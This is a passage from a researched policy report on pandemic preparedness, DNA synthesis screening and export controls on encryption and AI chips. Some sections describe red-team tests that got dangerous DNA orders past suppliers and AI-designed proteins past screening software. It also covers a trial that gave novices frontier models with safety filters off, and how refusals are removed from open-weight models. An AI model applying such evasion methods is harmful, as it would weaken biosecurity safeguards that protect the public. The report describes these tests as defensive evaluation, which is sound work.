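Better evidence is coming from two trials. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial that has put 848 conventional ultraviolet devices into 12 nursing homes, some with hidden filters that block the light so that nobody knows which are working. Far-UVC also needs checking for side effects, because it can produce ozone, which helps form fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small conference room with little ventilation, in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*. Buonanno and colleagues had seen no increase in ozone, but their room had 36 air changes an hour, which would have carried most of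 it away.

For now, the case for clean air as a pandemic defence rests mainly on physics and on measurements of virus in air. Trials in care homes and schools suggest that a few quiet purifiers in a building will not make a large difference, but none of them tested anything like 12 air changes an hour throughout a building, or a new virus to which nobody had immunity. Cost is not the main obstacle. Hay and colleagues estimate that filters for every care home in England would cost about £154 million over five years.

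### Why the money lapses between emergencies

Part of the reason is that success is invisible, as with any defence against rare events. A minister who buys masks that nobody uses looks wasteful, and the masks expire, so a successor has to replace them. Voters seem to make this worse. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of later damage.

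Emergency funding arrives in a burst and then stops. In September 2021, with COVID-19 still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness. Congress never funded most of it. When the money runs out, companies close production lines and health departments lose the trained staff they hired.

The usual answer is that governments should value these defences for their use against natural outbreaks, which are certain to come, and treat protection against attack as a bonus. As a hypothetical example, if a pandemic that costs $10 trillion comes once every fifty years, the expected cost is $200 billion a year. Defences that removed a tenth of that cost would be worth $20 billion a year to the world, even without any attacks and before counting lives saved. The White House plan would have cost between $6.5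 billion and $9.3 billion a year.

That looks like a bargain for the world, but the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its share of the saving might be only $5 billion a year. Counting only economic losses, it would pay more than it saved, and every other country would have a reason to let it pay. Nielsen describes the same public-good problem for safety in general.

The argument also supports some purchases better than others. Masks, clean air, sewage sequencing and rapid vaccine development help against almost any respiratory epidemic. BioWatch and most anthrax countermeasures can be justified only by the risk of attack. Smallpox vaccine seemed to belong in this second group until mpox spread. An attacker could also choose or alter a pathogen to evade a vaccine designed for natural strains, which is a reason to favour defences such as respirators that do not depend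 on knowing the virus.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Because safety in one country depends on what others detect and share, governments have also tried to agree on rules by treaty. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Governments secured its adoption by postponing the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Hindustan Times reports that they cannot begin ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex.

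Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and sequences in return for access to the vaccines, drugs and tests that others develop from them. In 2021 rich countries bought several times the vaccine doses they needed, so poorer countries want "ironclad guarantees" this time, Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute tells KBIA. Richer countries mainly want a database that scientists everywhere can use immediately, as they could in January 2020.

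Some governments propose a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with WHO. The contract might oblige a company to supply part of what it makes to poorer countries at a reduced price. WHO already has a somewhat similar arrangement for pandemic influenza. A closed database would give poorer countries leverage, but it would also control access to the information that vaccine developers need first, so any delay in registering would hold up their work when it is most urgent.

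Under the exchange outlined in the agreement, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, reports these terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*. Manufacturers would make these promises in binding contracts, which is encouraging given Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties with enforcement mechanisms do better than others. However, a contract with a company is less useful if the government where its factory is located blocks exports, and India and the European Union both restricted vaccine exports in 2021.

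Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026. At the September round, they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). He reports that delegates saw their positions converging, while Moon describes the agreement as in "continued limbo". Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and governments now aim to finish it for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

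Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, left WHO in January 2026. For now, the agreement does not guarantee any vaccine to a country that finds a new virus and shares its sequence.

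## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an access control meant to keep the genetic material for dangerous pathogens away from anyone who has no good reason to hold it. Private companies do most of the screening. It is intended to act earlier than masks, vaccines and clean air, which protect people after a pathogen has begun to spread.

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A researcher who needs a particular stretch of DNA uploads its letters to a supplier's website and receives a tube of it by post some days later. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, study cancer and engineer crops. Almost all orders are harmless, so a check that slows every customer down would hold back a good deal of useful research.

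### Why the suppliers are a chokepoint

Anyone who wanted a dangerous virus once needed a sample from an infected person or animal, or from a laboratory freezer that governments could guard. DNA synthesis weakened that protection because a terrorist might be able to build a virus knowing only its genetic sequence, as the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) explained in an early report. Scientists have published the sequences of many pathogens, and vaccine developers depend on that openness.

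Nobody can withdraw a DNA sequence once it has been published, but someone still has to make the DNA. That takes specialised equipment and chemistry, so most laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it cheaply and well. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge of biology and the physical ability to use it.

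Screening DNA orders restricts access less tightly than the equivalent controls for nuclear weapons, because DNA suppliers include small firms in many countries. Screening also doesn't stop people from collecting pathogens from nature or stealing them.

### How a supplier checks an order

Software first compares the ordered sequence against databases of known pathogens and toxins. It looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA (a close chemical relative of DNA that some viruses use instead) linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A match does not prove that an order is dangerous, because harmless microbes share many genes with their dangerous relatives. A staff member trained in biology must therefore review flagged orders.

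The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and does this kind of work, and what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a deadly virus. Depending on the answers, the supplier makes the DNA, asks for more evidence or turns the order down. It can also report a suspicious order to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. It keeps records so that investigators can trace a sale after an attack.

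Human review is the expensive part of screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening is more or less fixed, because each near match takes up a highly paid employee's time. Suppose, using invented figures, that suppliers receive a million orders, one of them malicious, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would have to examine about 10,000 orders to find the malicious one, which at an hour each is about five years of full-time work for one person.

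A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible firms lose some orders to competitors that don't screen, and that a single careless supplier can undo everyone else's work.

### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which saves researchers the wait for a delivery. But no outside company sees the sequences, so a rule that applies only to mail-order suppliers doesn't cover DNA made on these machines.

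The manufacturer can vet the buyer before selling a machine, but that check happens once, and the machine may later change hands or serve dozens of users. A stronger approach is to build screening into the machine, so that it cannot start a job until a screening service has approved the sequence. However, companies may not want to send confidential designs to an outside server, and some laboratories keep their equipment offline for security reasons.

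Most current benchtop DNA synthesisers make only short strands and need a skilled operator, so they do not yet replace commercial suppliers. If they improve, screening will have to cover a much larger number of machines instead of a modest number of suppliers, and governments would find the machines harder to track.

### Two decades of voluntary rules

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence, using DNA it had ordered from a company. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the work showed that synthesis could be used for harm as well as good, and private firms took the first steps against misuse. By the mid-2000s some of these firms had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

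In 2006, an advisory board advised the US government to issue guidelines, but some experts preferred to leave the details to industry. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when the technology changes, and it recommended voluntary codes reinforced by government policy. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol for screening, record keeping and reporting, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The government's guidance came a year later, in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), and was also voluntary.

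*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, describes how the guidance was broadened in 2023. The 2010 version covered only double-stranded DNA and only sequences unique to pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated. The revision extended to single strands and RNA, to benchtop machines, and to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism is on a government list. It also lowered the shortest length that suppliers should check from 200 base pairs to 50 nucleotides. (A base pair is one letter on each of DNA's two strands, so both units count letters along the chain.) A shorter threshold catches more sequences of concern but also produces more accidental matches for staff to review.

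President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made screening a condition of federal research funding. Under the White House's 2024 framework, suppliers would declare that they met the standard, and federally funded scientists would buy only from suppliers that had done so. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told researchers to expect the requirement from 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that instructed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

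They took 18 months, and in the meantime suppliers had to guess which parts of the old framework would survive. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the standard was due to shift on 13 October 2026 from catching sequences that resemble known threats to catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

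| Rule | Whom it binds | Shortest sequence to screen | What suppliers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody (advice to suppliers) | 200 base pairs | Sequences unique to regulated pathogens and toxins |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody (advice to suppliers, customers and machine makers) | 50 nucleotides | Anything that contributes to disease or toxicity |
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal life-science funding | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Regulated agents first, then a wider range from October 2026 |
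| 2026 national policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding | 50 nucleotides | Sequences on a list that a federal agency maintains |

### The national policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026 as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known by its document number, NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets out its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To earn and keep that status, a supplier has to:

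- screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers' identity;
- report flagged orders that it cannot resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers no longer vouch for their own screening. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the screening software and the suppliers. The tests include red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers. Verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so reporting no longer depends only on a supplier that might not want to lose the customer.

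Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks.

The penalties fall on grant recipients. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Agencies will also treat compliance as relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchasing. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

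In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports on interviews with the journal *Science* in which biologists and biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he finds some of its key terms vague and thinks the length threshold still leaves a gap. He also expects it to add heavily to the workload of institutions' biosafety officers. Gronvall is troubled that the rule on benchtop machines applies only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but does not require them to.

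How much of the policy works may depend on funding. NIST has to write standards, build tests and certify suppliers within a year, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money is certain. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the rule or accept untested suppliers, which would in effect bring back the honour system.

The most serious gap is that the policy binds only people who take federal research money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the policy can stop them only indirectly, by leading suppliers to screen every customer's orders. Esvelt hopes it will have this effect. A supplier that has already paid for verified software may well run every order through it, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to.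 A supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Congress would have to pass a law to close that gap in the United States. The main proposal in the Senate is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which the Republican Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the requirement would cover every supplier selling to American customers and would be enforced through audits and adversarial tests.

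The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and pass the merged bill early in the next Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the text. NTI wants the merged law to cover resellers and machine makers as well as suppliers, to include sales to foreign customers, and to give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules. A law would be harder to undo than executive policy, which has already changed direction once.

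The bills have unusual supporters. Major American suppliers have endorsed rules for the whole market because these would remove the advantage of competitors that skip the checks. An open letter of 3 June 2026, described in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for compulsory screening and record keeping. ChinaTalk names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those behind it. They have little to lose, since ChinaTalk observes that the burden falls on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI developers, but this does not make the argument wrong.

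Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers in poorer countries have no screening rules to follow, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers by ChinaTalk's count, so American rules alone would leave much of the market uncovered.

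Screening rules could spread without a treaty if a large market required them. A foreign firm that wants American customers would have to meet American standards, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that this could make screening a global norm in practice. The idea seems sound for large exporters, but it would have little effect on a small supplier that sells only at home.

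### What happened when researchers tested the system

Two tests suggest that a screening policy does not ensure that a supplier will stop a dangerous order. In the first, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tried to buy genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. After telling the FBI, they placed orders with 38 suppliers in 2023, and 36 sent the material.

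That is a failure rate of about 95 per cent. The team knew how screening works and designed its orders to evade it, so the figure does not show how often a careless novice would succeed. Sending the material was also legal, and only a skilled virologist could hope to recover a working virus from it. The result still counts heavily against the voluntary system, because the customers who matter most will try to avoid detection.

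The second test concerned the software. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues asked whether AI could defeat screening that relies on resemblance. Proteins are the molecules that genes encode, and AI design tools can propose new versions of a protein that may work like the original. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, generated more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern on a computer and submitted the corresponding sequences to four screening tools, which did not detect them reliably.

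As computer-security teams do with a newly discovered flaw, the researchers then warned the tool developers privately, helped to prepare updates, and published only after suppliers had had time to install them. The updated tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their original function. The team also placed the most sensitive data with an outside organisation that vets anyone who asks to see it.

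Nobody made any of these proteins for the study, so it does not show how many would have worked. Computer predictions of whether a protein works can be wrong either way, so the remaining 3 per cent is hard to interpret. The repair was fast, but it depended on well-meaning researchers finding the weakness first, and it helps only if a supplier uses one of the updated tools.

### How many suppliers have to take part

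Even perfect screening software can stop orders only at suppliers that run it. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, that their screening always works, and that a malicious buyer picks suppliers at random. The chance that the first three all screen is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, so the chance that at least one does not is about 49 per cent. If a share c of suppliers screen and the buyer tries n of them, the chance of finding at least one that does not screen is 1 − cⁿ.

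| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance of finding a gap in one try | In three tries | In ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

More than 98 per cent of suppliers would have to screen orders to keep a buyer who tries three suppliers from having a 5 per cent or greater chance of finding one that does not. A funding condition that persuades most suppliers to screen may therefore still leave much of the risk in place.

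Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those did it well, 72 per cent of suppliers would stop a dangerous order, and a buyer who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63 per cent chance of success. Meeting the targets would be a large improvement on the MIT result, but it would not reliably stop a persistent buyer.

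This calculation leaves out reporting, which improves the picture considerably. At 80 per cent coverage, there is a 20 per cent chance that the first supplier the buyer tries does not screen. The other 29 percentage points of the buyer's 49 per cent chance of success come from cases in which at least one supplier refuses the order before another accepts it. If every refusal leads to a prompt report, investigators would have a name, or at least a delivery address, in more than half of the successful cases. The policy's reporting rules may therefore matter as much as its software standards, if the FBI follows up quickly.

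Buyers do not choose suppliers at random, and an attacker who knew which ones were careless would need only one attempt. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This aim is hard to reconcile with a list of approved suppliers, which grant holders need to obey the rule. A law covering every supplier would remove most of this conflict.

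### Can AI make up for a lack of skill?

The importance of screening depends on what other obstacles an attacker faces. The traditional obstacle is skill. Virology involves a lot of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Biosecurity experts have worried that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could supply this knowledge.

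LLMs seem able to help with virology problems on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult troubleshooting questions, and three dozen leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22 per cent. Novices using LLMs scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

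In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its sequence. They used a harmless virus that laboratories work with routinely. They were trained only in safety and how to use an LLM, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

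The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

That interval includes both a large harm and a large benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but far fewer people succeeded. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

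More detailed measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the LLM group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task, and a larger share of the group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the LLM group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the others, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

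Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits the idea that novices lacked hands-on technique, which is easier to learn from video than from text. A later study by the non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), points to another cause. It reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. In the DNA-assembly task, for example, models recommended the wrong materials or method. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same errors, which novices had no way to recognise.

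How much bad advice from models held novices back, as opposed to poor manual skill, matters for policy because better models would fix only the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same questions. They did not test new novices in a laboratory, so the size of the effect on actual success remains unknown.

Relying on ignorance as the main protection would be a mistake. AI companies can make their models refuse dangerous questions, but these refusals are easier to remove from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. A DNA supplier's refusal to fill an order works equally well however much expert advice the buyer has. The trial did not test this obstacle, because the researchers gave participants the DNA and equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain.

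AI can weaken screening somewhat, as the work on redesigned proteins shows, but suppliers can update their software for every customer at once. Screening helps least against trained scientists who can obtain a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Gronvall therefore calls it one tool among many, and she would like more money to go to vaccines and hospitals.

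## Export controls on encryption software and on AI chips

Like DNA screening, export controls require sellers to find out who is buying before they ship. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from foreigners, although anyone with a copy could duplicate it for free. Since 2022 it has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips, which very few companies can make, from China.

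### How a licensing rule works

A licensing rule starts with a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the American list for dual-use goods. The list describes goods by what they can do rather than by brand, so most entries include a threshold. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Exporting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence, as does exporting some slower chips.

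To sell a listed good abroad, an exporter applies for a licence and names the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, and they may later check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For foreign firms that American courts cannot easily reach, the bigger threat is being put on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. US rules also cover some foreign goods made with American tools or software, so the US government can restrict chips made in Taiwan.

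A licence does not show where a chip goes after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the chip rules depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: checking how a buyer uses the chips, detecting diversion through third countries and stopping buyers from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere.

### Encryption as a munition

An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and for decades the government listed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. In 1992 software companies got quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Anything stronger usually required an arms-export licence, with exceptions for uses such as banking.

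Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, so a computer that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 1,100 seconds. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same computer would need almost a trillion times the age of the universe to try them all.

| Key length | Time to try every key at a billion a second | Time at a million times that speed |
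|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | A thousandth of a second |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | 72 seconds |
| 128 bits | About 10²² years | About 10¹⁶ years |

Ordinary computers of the 1990s were much slower than this, but 40 bits was already too few. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to break the 40-bit encryption on one message from the Netscape web browser in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

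Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading without a licence. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

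Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 after it told him that the export rules required him to get a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. He argued that source code is speech. A federal judge agreed, and in 1999 so did two of the three judges on an appeal panel. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case therefore left no binding appeal ruling, although another federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

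By then the controls were also hurting American companies. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review, and it let programmers post source code online if they notified officials.

The controls had been of some use to the government. Netscape and Microsoft could not ignore the law as easily as an anonymous uploader could, so most foreign users of their browsers had weak encryption for years. That presumably helped the intelligence agencies, though nobody outside them can say how much. But the people with the strongest reasons to hide their messages could download PGP.

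### The weak versions that stayed behind

American companies had complied by building "export-grade" options into their software, and many of these options remained after the rules no longer required them. Besides the 40-bit limit, the rules had capped a different kind of key, the RSA public key, at 512 bits. RSA keys have to be much longer because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw involving these 512-bit keys.

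An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as the wireless router in a café, could change a browser's request to a website into one for export-grade encryption. About a third of secure websites still offered it, and bugs in several major browsers made them accept the weak key. The attacker could then factor that key in about seven hours on rented computers, for roughly $100. Many sites reused the same key for long periods, so factoring one key could expose many visitors.

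Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a secret key. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computing on that prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. This exposed around 7 per cent of the million most popular websites. The export limits had lapsed fifteen years earlier but still put people in the United States and elsewhere at risk.

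### Why chips are easier to control

Unlike encryption software, AI chips are physical goods that can't be downloaded. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, using software that comes mainly from US suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them and relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one.

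In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner says a control should be judged by what the buyer will do instead. A ban on selling light bulbs to a country would achieve nothing, because the country could buy them from many other suppliers. But only one company knows how to build EUV machines. Rules for nuclear suppliers similarly rely on the scarcity of uranium enrichment equipment.

Smuggling also does less to weaken controls on chips than controls on software. One leaked copy of PGP could be duplicated for every user in the world, but a smuggled chip adds only itself to China's supply, so a control that stops half the chips still reduces that supply.

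### Nine changes in four years

| Date | Change to the American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences become compulsory for sending the best AI chips, and many chipmaking tools, to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to avoid the 2022 rule |
| December 2024 | New controls cover high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule extends chip licensing to the whole world |
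| April 2025 | The H20, a slower chip for China, needs a licence |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of the much faster H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad |

The 2022 rule applied to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection speed criterion, which brought both chips under the rule.

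Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 is 15 per cent of the H100's. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. Like the export-grade browser, the H20 was designed to sit just below a legal threshold, but a slow chip in China does not weaken anyone's computer in the United States.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. About 18 close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them, and everyone else had quotas. The usual quota was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country over three years. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and the new administration dropped the rule before its main requirements took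 effect.

American and Chinese policy on the China-specific chips then changed several times. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after which China limited H20 imports. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the terms limited shipments to half the number sold to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, which made them subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

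In March 2026, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* described reports that Beijing had agreed to allow the imports. By November, Beijing was withholding permission for large shipments and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

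### The rule on rented chips

Instead of buying a chip, a company can rent time on one in a foreign data centre and send its work over the internet. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Data centres for Chinese customers multiplied in Malaysia and neighbouring countries.

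The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre anywhere provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the limit equals about 760 H100s, well under half the number of comparable chips that DeepSeek used for V3. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence or drop those customers. The exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and the rule treats a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

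The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks videos or products for users. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, run such systems and also build advanced AI models, so officials will have to tell the two uses apart within one company. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where certain approved entities are exempt.

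BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies was illegal all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. The policy could loosen again. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell China its current Blackwell chips in two or three years.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

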